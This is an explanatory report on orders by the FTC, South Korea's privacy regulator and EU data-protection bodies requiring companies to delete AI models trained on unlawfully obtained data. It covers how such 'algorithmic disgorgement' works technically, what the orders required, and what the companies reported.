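# Court and regulator orders to destroy trained AI models, and what they teach about rollback

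## What it means to destroy a trained model

A model-destruction order from a court or regulator requires a company to delete an artificial-intelligence model it has trained. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that introduced the remedy in 2019, calls it "algorithmic disgorgement"; legal scholars also use "model deletion" and "algorithmic destruction". Before then, an agency that caught a company misusing personal data would usually fine it, make it delete the data and require better conduct in future. The newer orders also cover what the company built from the data.

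In May 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had carried out the deletions and was selling face recognition to businesses and governments.

Training a model leaves a company with many files, and "destroying the model" means different things depending on which files the company deletes and what it does next.

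### How photos become weights

A company's face-recognition service might take a photo from a customer and report whether it shows someone already enrolled. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. The weights start out arbitrary, so the output is useless. In training, a program feeds labeled photos through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, until photos of the same person reliably produce similar outputs and photos of different people do not.

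In *The Deletion Remedy*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes the weights as the core of the model and the main asset that the training budget buys. The weights determine what output a given input produces, so anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without repeating the training.

Training is a calculation that takes the training photos, D, and returns the model's weights, w. Using the model is a second calculation, f(x, w), which takes a new photo x and the weights and returns an answer. Because the second calculation doesn't use D, the company could delete every training photo and the service would run exactly as before. Tiffany Li, another legal scholar, calls what the data leaves behind an "algorithmic shadow". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum built the recognition services it sold to business customers partly with app users' faces,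 but never shared users' photos with those customers. The customers therefore had none of those photos to delete.

An engineer also can't open the file of weights and cut out the part that came from one person. Each photo slightly changes a huge number of weights, and every other photo changes the same ones. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish deleting improperly used data from removing its effects on a model. They write that for large models "just delete the data" is not a viable strategy, in part because it is so hard to determine what effect any particular item had.

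Models can memorize some of their training data and reproduce it on request. Wilf-Townsend cites 2023 work in which Google researchers extracted over 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. Deleting the original files of those examples would still leave copies encoded in the model's weights.

### What else training leaves behind

The finished weights have relatives, and most of the difficulty in carrying out an order comes from them.

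While the face-recognition model trains, the company periodically saves copies of its weights, called **checkpoints**, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. A late checkpoint is itself a working model, and an engineer can resume training from it.

Suppose an airport licenses the service and finds that it does badly on footage from dim overhead cameras. The company then trains the model further on the airport's footage. The resulting fine-tuned model has its own weights, but most of its skill still comes from the old ones.

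**Embeddings.** The network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents the face. Everalbum's help page called it "a string of numbers". The service declares a match when two embeddings are close enough. Because it compares embeddings rather than photos, it can delete an enrolled person's photo and still recognize them.

**Derived datasets** hold data that someone has computed, labeled or generated from other data or from a model's outputs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum made four between September 2017 and August 2019 by combining millions of faces cut from users' photos with faces from public collections. Its scripts removed blurry, tiny and duplicate images and kept people with enough tagged pictures, so the name tags users had typed in to organize their albums helped sort the training material.

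**Distillation.** The airport also wants a version small enough to run inside a door lock. The company gathers a fresh set of face photos, records the embedding that its large model (the teacher) gives for each, and trains a small model (the student) to produce the same embeddings. The student has never processed the original photos, but it learned from a model that had.

If an order names only "the model", the parties can dispute whether it covers each item on this list. The FTC usually addresses this with a broad defined term, "Affected Work Product", which covers models or algorithms developed in whole or in part with the data at issue. The term covers fine-tuned models more easily than embeddings, which are a model's output rather than a model. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum (a settlement in which the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations)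 therefore has separate deletion clauses for photos, embeddings and models.

### Deleting, destroying, withdrawing, rolling back

People who call for a company to "get rid of" a model may have any of four acts in mind.

| Act | What the company does | What still exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Erases the training photos | The model, working as before, and everything made from it |
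| Destroying a model | Erases the weights | The photos and embeddings, plus any checkpoints, fine-tuned models and students that the company did not also erase |
| Withdrawing a model | Ends access to it | The weights, intact, and every copy in other hands |
| Rolling back | Puts an earlier version in its place | Both versions |

In 2023 the FTC charged Amazon with keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and using them to train speech recognition. The resulting order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve models in future, but it did not require Amazon to delete any existing model. Those models kept whatever they had learned from the recordings. Wilf-Townsend rightly does not count the case as model deletion, though some other commentators do.

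A company that erases a model's weights but keeps the data can train the model again, losing only time and money. Retraining can be expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But a face-recognition model is much smaller, and a firm that still has its photos and training code might simply accept the expense of retraining. This is why orders to destroy a model nearly always also require the company to delete the data.

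Withdrawal is the quickest of the four and the easiest to reverse. Everalbum closed the Ever app in September 2020, some months before the FTC's order became final. It had used its most recent recognition technology both in the app and in the services it sold to businesses, so closing the app took the technology away from one set of users but did not by itself delete or change the weights. When a company switches off access to a model behind a website or programming interface, the files stay on its disks and it can switch access on again. If customers have copies of the weights on their own machines, they can keep using the model after the company switches off its servers.

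Engineers normally roll back to an older version when a new one malfunctions, and this works well. Whether rolling back also fixes a problem with bad data depends on the data used to train the older version, which may not be any better. Everalbum's third dataset, from June 2018, left out people the company believed lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union, but it drew on users elsewhere, who had no way to turn face recognition off. Its fourth, from August 2019, used only the faces of users who had turned face recognition on or clicked "Yes" when the app asked. Rolling back from the later model to the earlier one would have put into service a model built with less consent.

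### What an order is for

Which of these acts is enough depends on the regulator's purpose. Regulators and scholars have offered four purposes, and a single order may serve several.

The FTC's commissioners have mainly justified destroying models as a way to take away what a company gained by breaking the law. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the settlement made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", a phrase that the World Privacy Forum highlighted in *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. In the same statement he complained that the FTC had earlier let violators keep technologies that drew much of their value from ill-gotten data. Companies usually collect data to build a product, so a company that loses the photos but keeps the model still has the product it wanted, and it can use the model to help train the next one. This argument assumes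 that the model's value came from the unlawful data, which is plausible for a face recognizer built with millions of users' faces but much less so for a language model in which the unlawful material is a tiny fraction of the training data.

A second purpose is to end continuing intrusions on people's privacy. Someone whose address a model has memorized remains exposed for as long as the model runs. A company can also use a model to infer things that people would prefer not to disclose, such as their health or religion, and Wilf-Townsend points out that these inferences can be about people who were never in the training data. Deleting the data but keeping the model doesn't help any of these people, and neither does a fine, because a company that has paid it can carry on using the model.

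Harmful use can also be grounds for an order, even if the training data was lawful. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, settled in a 2024 final order, the FTC alleged that the company's face-recognition system had misidentified customers as criminals. The case concerned the harm these errors caused shoppers, so nobody had to show that the system's makers had stolen any photos.

The last purpose is to deter other companies. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, another FTC commissioner, wrote that model deletion should send a clear message to firms tempted to train on illicit data: "Not worth it." A large enough fine could in principle do the same, as Wilf-Townsend concedes, but deletion spares the regulator from putting a dollar figure on a privacy harm and then guessing what sum would trouble a very large company. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use one of its main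 statutory powers to make companies hand over past profits. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the scholarship for the online journal Jotwell, suspects that the commissioners who championed model deletion may also have wanted to replace that lost remedy.

### Data-based and use-based orders

These purposes don't all call for the same kind of order. Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that regulators have been using one name for "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics" (quoted in Jotwell). A data-based order destroys a model because of how the company made it, while a use-based order does so because of how its use affects people, whatever data went into it.

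Data-based orders derive from the old rule that wrongdoers should not profit from their wrongs, so they require a wrong and some link between it and the model. Use-based orders are closer to a product recall. When a car's brakes keep failing, the regulator can seek a recall without proving that anyone at the factory behaved badly; a pattern of hazardous defects is enough. Recalls also range from a warning label or minor repair to a halt in production with refunds, and Lee would like remedies for AI to have a similar range. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss alternatives that include injunctions, fine-tuning the faulty model and filtering its outputs. The European Union's AI Act already uses product-safety terms, giving authorities powers of "withdrawal" and "recall" over AI systems.

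The distinction is harder to draw in actual orders. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid was about how the company used face recognition, but the deletion requirement was based on data. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos of customers that it had gathered while running the system, along with any models derived from them. Because Rite Aid had acquired the technology from outside vendors, the deletion clause did not cover the model that misidentified shoppers unless a vendor had trained it further on those images. A separate five-year ban on using face recognition kept that model out of Rite Aid's stores.

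The same outcome can therefore succeed under one purpose and fail under another. Suppose the face-recognition company destroys every model it trained on unlawfully collected photos, buys licensed photos, and trains a replacement that is just as accurate and makes just as many false matches. This gives the people in the old photos what they were owed, but it does nothing for a shopper whom a guard stops because of a false match. Now suppose the company instead withdraws the original model and locks the weights in a vault. The false matches stop that day, which is all that a recall aims at, but the company still owns a model made from other people's faces and could train a new model to imitate it next year.

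Everalbum, later renamed Paravision, told the FTC that it trained the technology it was then selling only on public datasets, on images of employees who had consented in writing, and on images from suppliers with a contractual duty to obtain consent. If that is accurate and the deletions were complete, the company is no longer intruding on its app's users through its own models. It is harder to say whether the company lost what it had gained, because its engineers had spent two years learning to build face recognition using those users' faces, and no order can delete what they learned. The order did not force the company out of face recognition, but the FTC never asked for that. It left the company free to use people's faces as long as it first obtained their express consent.

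## What the FTC's orders required and what companies did

In November 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had profiled American voters from their Facebook activity, to delete the algorithms it had made from the data. The company had filed for bankruptcy eighteen months earlier. Over the next five years the agency put similar clauses into settlements with a photo app, a children's weight-loss program, a classroom platform, a maker of doorbell cameras and a pharmacy chain. The orders differed in what the companies had to delete, how soon, and whether they had to pursue copies held by others.

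### Cambridge Analytica

Commissioner Noah Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, describes how the profiling worked. In 2014, Americans earned a few dollars by taking a personality survey and letting a Facebook app collect their profiles, including the public pages they had "liked". Aleksandr Kogan, the University of Cambridge researcher who ran the app, used the answers and likes to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone. At the time, Facebook also let some apps collect the likes of a user's friends. About 250,000 to 270,000 people authorized the app, which then gathered data on 50 to 65 million of their friends who had not taken the survey. The algorithm could score these friends from their likes, and the scores became useful to political campaigns once Kogan and the company had matched them to voter records.

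Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The company and Kogan then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information, but the app kept collecting each participant's Facebook ID. The first deception count was based on that promise.

The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days to delete the Facebook data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from it. This wording is broader than the "Affected Work Product" of later orders, because it covers the personality scores and matched voter lists as well as the algorithm. Within the same ten days, the company had to provide the names, addresses and phone numbers of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. It did not have to ask those people to delete anything, although the FTC could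 have used the list to look for remaining copies. Within thirty days, the company had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had finished.

The FTC already knew that such assurances could be unreliable. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and the affiliate SCL Elections certified that they had. According to Phillips, other people or companies still held the data, or models based on it, when the FTC brought its case. The FTC required another certificate, this time with a criminal penalty for lying.

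Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, which under the FTC's rules allowed the commissioners to treat the allegations as fact. The company's bankruptcy trustee commented only on the wording of the order. Kogan and the former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data. The company had already stopped doing business when the FTC issued the order, so it did not lose a product.

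### Everalbum's three deletion clauses

The Everalbum order of May 7, 2021 bound a company that was still selling face recognition. In it the FTC set a separate deadline and scope for each kind of material:

- Within 30 days, by June 6, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, by August 5, it had to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to their creation.
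- Within the same 90 days it had to delete any Affected Work Product, which here meant anything built with biometric information from users of the Ever app. "Biometric information" included ordinary photos of faces.

The order's clause on embeddings makes an exception for users who consented, but its clause on models does not. The company therefore had to delete even a model trained on the August 2019 dataset, which held only consenting users' faces. Some summaries of the case describe the order more narrowly than its text, as covering only models trained without consent.

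The order was more lenient on photos. It required deletion only for people who had tried to leave, because the FTC had alleged that Everalbum kept their photos after promising to delete them. A different provision stopped Everalbum from training a new model on the remaining photos. It barred the company from using a user's biometric information to make embeddings or train face recognition until it had explained all the purposes, separately from any privacy policy, and obtained the user's express consent. This provision did not apply to products offered only to users outside the United States.

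For each of the three deletions, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it was done. The order did not require the company to list the models, say where copies had been stored or describe how they were erased. It also did not require an outside examiner to check the deletions, or require Everalbum to contact business customers who might have received a model. The order bound the company's officers, employees and agents, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who had notice of it. That would not usually include an ordinary customer.

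Everalbum could keep material that a government agency requested or that the law required it to preserve, including as evidence in a pending lawsuit. Without this exception, an order could force a company to violate either the order or its duty to preserve evidence, because a company facing a claim from its users may have to preserve the same photos and models that a regulator wants destroyed. To prevent the exception from being used to keep material indefinitely, the order required each sworn statement to describe in detail what the company had retained and which legal obligation prevented its deletion. Another sworn statement was due thirty days after the obligation ended.

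The orders also let the FTC check compliance for twenty years. It can demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interview willing employees, and have its staff pose as customers. The company must create records for ten years, including everything needed to show full compliance. Each breach can bring a civil penalty. These powers are considerable, but the agency has to choose to use them.

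### What Paravision reported

Paravision, formerly Everalbum, filed its compliance report on May 5, 2022, signed by its chief executive under penalty of perjury. The company wrote that it had closed the Ever app "approximately nine months" before the order, but the app closed on September 30, 2020, a little over seven months before it.

The report has only one sentence on deletion, in which Paravision wrote that it had submitted its statements on time, "confirming it deleted the data" required under all three clauses. "Data" must include the models here, since the third clause covered only models. The sentence doesn't give the number of models, any dates or a description of what the company did. The company did attach about thirty signed forms in which managers and employees acknowledged receiving a copy of the order.

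The brevity is not evidence of bad faith. The order required separate sworn statements on deletion, which Paravision says it filed, and even those needed to include little more than confirmation. But the order's one-year reporting clause required the company to describe "in detail" whether and how it had complied, and about the models it reported only that it had. Whether a sworn statement of this kind is adequate proof depends on how well a company can trace its own copies.

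Paravision wrote that the technology it was selling had not been trained on any information collected through the Ever app, and that the suppliers that sold it training images were all outside the United States and the European Economic Area. It also said that its technology, a year after the order and without the old models, was still among the highest ranked in the world in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, a US government benchmark.

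The report does not say when Paravision trained the replacement models, which affects how much the order achieved. The FTC published the proposed settlement in January 2021 and the deadline for destroying the old models fell in August, so Paravision had about seven months in which it still had those models and knew it would have to destroy them. If it built the replacements in that period, its engineers could have used the old models to sort new photos, find mislabeled faces or set a target for accuracy. If it had finished the replacements before January, it lost little by destroying models it had already replaced. Paravision's assurance that its products were not *trained on* Ever users' information would be accurate if the replacements were finished before January, and could be accurate even if engineers later used the old models to help build them. An order that required Paravision to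 disclose the training date and the models used in the process would have shown which of these happened.

### Children's data, with or without a model

The next order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app and website for children as young as eight, owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Nobody had identified a model for the order to destroy. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged children under 13 to claim they were older, and that hundreds of users later changed their birthdates to show they were under 13 and kept their access. Kurbo recorded users' food, weight and activity, along with their names and email addresses. The government charged the companies under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) rule, which requires a website for children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's data.

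In March 2022 the companies settled, agreeing to pay a $1.5 million penalty and delete data and models. They had 30 days to destroy information from accounts without parental notice and consent, and 90 days to destroy any Affected Work Product and swear that they had, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The order defined Affected Work Product as the Everalbum order had, but with children's personal information in place of biometric information. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identified the case as the first use of the remedy to enforce the children's privacy rule.

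But the complaint did not allege that the companies had trained a model on the children's data. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted this and that the settlement identified no work product to be deleted. The firm concluded that the FTC might seek to destroy algorithms even where the violation had nothing to do with them. This seems right as a description of how the agency tends to draft its orders, though calling the clause a penalty goes too far in this case. If Kurbo had no such model, the clause required only a sworn statement. If it did have one, say to predict which children would stop logging their meals, the clause would stop the company from keeping what it had learned from their records. The companies themselves had to decide which was true, because no one else had listed what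 they had to delete.

Two FTC settlements in 2023 required companies to delete models, but only the second involved an allegation about training. Edmodo, an online platform for schools, settled charges that it had used children's information for advertising without valid consent. It agreed to delete models built with information for which it had neither a parent's consent nor a school's authorization. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States, and the FTC suspended its $6 million penalty because the company could not pay. Ring, Amazon's maker of doorbell and home security cameras, settled charges that it had let staff and contractors view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. It agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

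### Rite Aid and the vendors' copies

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used its vendors' face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or causing other trouble. According to the FTC, two outside companies helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer to someone whose image had been added to the database thousands of miles away, and employees who trusted the alerts followed people around, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid had not asked either vendor how thoroughly the system had been tested for accuracy.

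The settlement addressed this wrongful use with a deletion clause based on data, a mismatch that Christina Lee has criticized. A federal judge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024. In its *Decision* of March 5, the FTC added matching terms to a 2010 order against Rite Aid, which it accused the company of also violating.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* required Rite Aid to delete, within 45 days, the photos and videos it had used in running face recognition, together with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". The Everalbum order had needed a separate clause to cover embeddings, which the FTC avoided here by adding "data" to the list.

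The larger change concerned third parties. Within 60 days Rite Aid had to:

- identify every third party, other than government bodies, that had received the images or anything derived from them;
- send each one the FTC's complaint and order, with a written notice that the agency alleged unfair use of the images;
- describe the biometric information at issue and instruct the recipient to delete the images and any derived data, models or algorithms;
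- demand written confirmation, and forward each reply to the FTC within ten days of receiving it.

If a vendor had used pictures of Rite Aid's shoppers to improve its own face-recognition model, Rite Aid would thus have to tell it to delete that model, even though the FTC had not charged the vendor with anything. Cambridge Analytica only had to name its recipients, but Rite Aid also had to write to them and show the FTC both the letters and the replies.

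Yet a letter from a former customer does not have the force of a court order. The clause required Rite Aid to demand confirmation, but it has no further step for a vendor that refuses or ignores the letter. A vendor might reply that it had mixed the images into a large training set years before and would not destroy its main product because of a case against another company. The FTC could then investigate the vendor or argue that it was acting in concert with Rite Aid, but either step would begin a new dispute. Because of the exception for government bodies, a police force that received pictures from Rite Aid would not get the letter.

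The order addresses the harm from false matches with a five-year ban on face recognition, followed by required assessments, neither of which requires anyone to destroy a model. Once the ban ends, Rite Aid must assess any such system in writing before using it and at least once a year afterwards. The assessment must cover the likelihood and consequences of errors, the source of the training data, and how closely those data resemble the people in its stores.

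| Order | Alleged wrong | What had to go | Deadline | Proof required | Reach to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook data under a false promise of anonymity | Data and all work product from it, including algorithms and equations | 10 days | Sworn statement within 30 days | Company names every recipient to the FTC |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Deactivated users' photos; embeddings made without consent; all models built with Ever users' biometric information | 30 days for photos, 90 for embeddings and models | Sworn statement for each; compliance report after a year | No duty to contact recipients |
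| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parental notice and consent | Data without consent; any models built with the children's data | 30 days for data, 90 for models | Sworn statement on models | None in the deletion clauses |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition without reasonable safeguards against harm | Images from the system; data, models and algorithms derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement; third parties' replies forwarded to the FTC | Company instructs recipients to delete within 60 days |

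The FTC set longer deadlines after the first order, which makes sense for companies that had to search working systems. The proof it required changed much less. In all four cases, the main evidence that a model is gone is a statement from the company that built or used it.

In 2024 the FTC also applied the remedy to companies that traded in data. X-Mode, a broker of phone location data, had to delete its past location data and the products it had made from them, unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. Because X-Mode could keep a product without consent by anonymizing the data, the order's effectiveness depends on how thoroughly it does so. Avast, which makes antivirus software, had sold its users' browsing histories through its subsidiary Jumpshot. It had to delete the histories it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with products and algorithms Jumpshot derived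 from them. The telehealth company Cerebral, accused of passing patients' information to advertisers, agreed to delete most of the data it did not need for treatment, payment or its health-care operations.

### The legal power behind the orders

No statute expressly gives the FTC the power to destroy a model. Its main authority comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. The FTC accused Everalbum of deception over its statements about face recognition, and Rite Aid of unfair practices.

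When the FTC finds a violation, it can order the company to cease and desist. Phillips relied on a 1965 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, to show that the order can also go beyond the violation, because the decision allows the agency to frame an order broadly enough to prevent similar illegal practices in future. That case was about a faked demonstration in a shaving-cream commercial, and the order stopped the company from making similar ones. Requiring a company to destroy something it already owns goes further, and the precedent doesn't obviously cover it.

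The agency can instead ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b) of the Act. For decades it also used this route to recover money, but in April 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section does not authorize this. The FTC can still seek civil penalties from a company that breaks an existing order or certain rules. Kurbo paid a penalty because it was charged under the COPPA rule, and Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier order in the Cambridge Analytica affair. A company that deceives its users for the first time, without breaking such a rule or order, will often face no penalty, as happened with Everalbum. In a case like that, the model may be the only thing of value that the FTC can take.

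The Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement both came before the *AMG* ruling, so the dates do not support the idea that model deletion began as a substitute for the lost money. But the ruling did make the remedy more useful to the agency.

Companies may also be able to use *AMG* to argue against deletion orders. The Court treated an injunction under section 13(b) as a way to stop present and future conduct, and disgorgement as a way to undo past gains. A company could argue that "algorithmic disgorgement" is, as its name suggests, a way to undo past gains, and so falls outside section 13(b). The FTC would answer that a company still selling a model built from deceptively obtained data is still profiting from the deception, and that deleting the model ends this. That answer is weaker when the deceived users' data made little difference to the model.

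No judge had to rule on a contested order in any of the cases above. Companies that settle give up the right to contest the order, as Everalbum and Rite Aid both did. National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* notes that a formal Commission opinion is a higher form of precedent than a settlement. The Cambridge Analytica case produced such an opinion, but the company had defaulted, so no opposing lawyer had challenged the Commission's reasoning on remedies.

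The choice of defendants helps explain why this remedy hasn't been tested in court. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Edmodo had left the US market, Kurbo had no known model to lose, and Rite Aid had switched off its system in 2020 and later gone bankrupt. Everalbum had more at stake, but it was a small company and could train replacements. Ring had Amazon's money behind it but still settled. The FTC has yet to try this remedy on a company whose main product is a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and such a company would have a strong reason to fight. Until one does, the orders are much better evidence of what companies will agree to than of what a court would impose.

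### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

A commission with a Republican chairman issued the Cambridge Analytica order and proposed the one against Everalbum, so the remedy was not partisan at the start. But under Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025, the agency has moved away from orders that restrict AI companies.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant. The agency had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving customers the means to produce false reviews, and the order barred the company from offering a service for generating reviews or testimonials. After reopening the case, the FTC concluded that its original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It was responding to the administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for a review of past FTC orders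 on those grounds.

Rytr never had to delete a model, so the decision did not repeal any deletion clause. But it shows that an FTC order lasts only as long as commissioners want to keep it. If the agency changes its mind, a company can resume offering a banned service, but it can't replace erased weights unless it still has the means to train them again. Destruction is therefore harder for a later commission to reverse than a ban on use, even when the original order was a mistake.

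The OkCupid case is closer to Everalbum, since it too involved face recognition and a broken privacy promise. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the head of the AI company Clarifai wrote to one of the dating site's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. OkCupid had no business relationship with Clarifai, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it. The site gave Clarifai nearly three million photos, with demographic and location information, and set no limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not permit this. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its owner, Match, then concealed the transfer for years, and in announcing the settlement it added that they had tried to obstruct its investigation.

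The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the settlement filed on March 30, bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share and delete personal information, and requires the usual records and reports. It has no deletion clause, doesn't require OkCupid to ask for the photos back, and places no duty on Clarifai, which was not a defendant. The law firm Venable's note *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls the case the first privacy action under section 5 since Ferguson became chairman, and says the settlement lacks the compliance-program and notice duties found in many earlier ones.

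The FTC had no authority to impose a penalty for these violations, but that doesn't explain why the OkCupid order has no deletion clause. The FTC also lacked that authority against Everalbum and still obtained the destruction of its models. It may have mattered more that OkCupid had only supplied the photos and someone else had trained on them, but the FTC could still have asked OkCupid to seek deletion. Rite Aid's order had already required the company to write to recipients, demand deletion and forward their answers, and OkCupid had a single, known recipient.

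Clarifai says it deleted the material. The settlement order did not require this, though some accounts credit the settlement with it. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not passed the data to anyone else.

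Clarifai may have deleted the photos and the models without an order, under pressure from the investigation, the press and a member of Congress. If so, the people in the photos are better off, but they waited more than eleven years. The assurance that the models were deleted went to a congressional office with no power to inspect Clarifai's servers. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them.

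## Model destruction in courts and under other regulators

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a trained model over the developer's objection. Several plaintiffs have asked for such an order, most prominently *The New York Times* in its suit against OpenAI. Some of these suits settled with no known requirement to destroy a model, and in others the judge has not yet reached remedies. If a court has issued such an order, it was probably in a trade-secret dispute, because judges often seal the details of those cases.

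Privacy regulators outside the United States have claimed more power to order the destruction of models than courts have used. South Korea's privacy regulator has told a company to destroy a model, and privacy regulators in the European Union have agreed that they could do the same.

### South Korea's order to Alipay

KakaoPay is a South Korean mobile wallet that people can use in Apple's App Store. To predict whether a customer would have enough money, Apple had the payment company Alipay calculate a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score for each user. Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases one at a time or in a batch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

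South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, the PIPC (2025), found that KakaoPay had supplied the data for this without its users' consent. Between April and July 2018, KakaoPay sent Alipay three batches of data on about 16 million people to build the scoring model. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and how often each person had topped up, paid or transferred money in the past week. From June 2019 to May 2024, KakaoPay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people, and Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. The data covered Android users too, although the scores were for Apple's store.

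In January 2025 the PIPC imposed penalties of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) on KakaoPay and 2.4 billion won on Apple. It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model, reasoning that Alipay had built it on unlawfully transferred data and that destroying it would deal with the root of the violation. In its announcement, the PIPC gave no deadline and did not say how Alipay should prove the deletion or what should happen to scores it had already passed to Apple.

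The order took away one component of an Alipay service for one client, because KakaoPay was the only Korean payment method for which Alipay calculated these scores. In IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min wrote that the case shows regulators will go after "the crown jewels" when a company has gathered its data unlawfully, which overstates what Alipay stood to lose. Three months later, the PIPC ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to delete data it had unlawfully sent abroad. Min does not mention a model in describing that order.

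KakaoPay sued to overturn the sanctions against it, but the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all its claims on June 11, 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court held users had agreed to let KakaoPay handle their data for identification, authentication and billing, but not for scoring. *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* (Kang, 2026) reports that KakaoPay has appealed and argues that it merely outsourced a task to Alipay.

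The court did not have to decide whether the PIPC can make a company destroy a model, because Alipay did not bring the suit. The appeal could still matter to Alipay, because the reason for destroying the model would no longer hold if a higher court found the transfers lawful. By then, however, the model may already have been destroyed.

It is unclear whether Alipay has complied, as neither it nor the PIPC appears to have publicly confirmed that the model is gone. In December 2025 the PIPC checked 108 orders and recommendations due in the first half of the year and found that the recipients had carried out 103 of them or submitted plans to do so. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) names Meta, several cloud providers and two universities among those that had made changes, but not Alipay.

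### When EU regulators can erase a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Developers have argued that the GDPR does not cover trained models because they contain only numbers. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, to settle the question.

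The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) requires a case-by-case decision on whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the training subjects' data from the weights or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model. Data protection authorities must consider every means that the developer or an outsider is reasonably likely to use. A language model that outputs a private person's address when prompted would fail this test. So would a model designed to reveal information about the people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

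If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to the weights themselves. Velli (2024) points to Article 17, under which people can request the erasure of data that a company has processed unlawfully. Under the opinion, a regulator could respond to unlawful training with a fine or a temporary limit on processing. It could also order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

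The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the GDPR does not apply to the use of an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law to train it. The regulator can still fine the developer for the original violation, but a European developer who trained on stolen records could keep the model by showing that it doesn't leak them. That protects the people in the records but lets the developer keep what it gained from them. The FTC's orders, by contrast, required companies to delete models built from ill-gotten data, whether or not anyone could extract the data.

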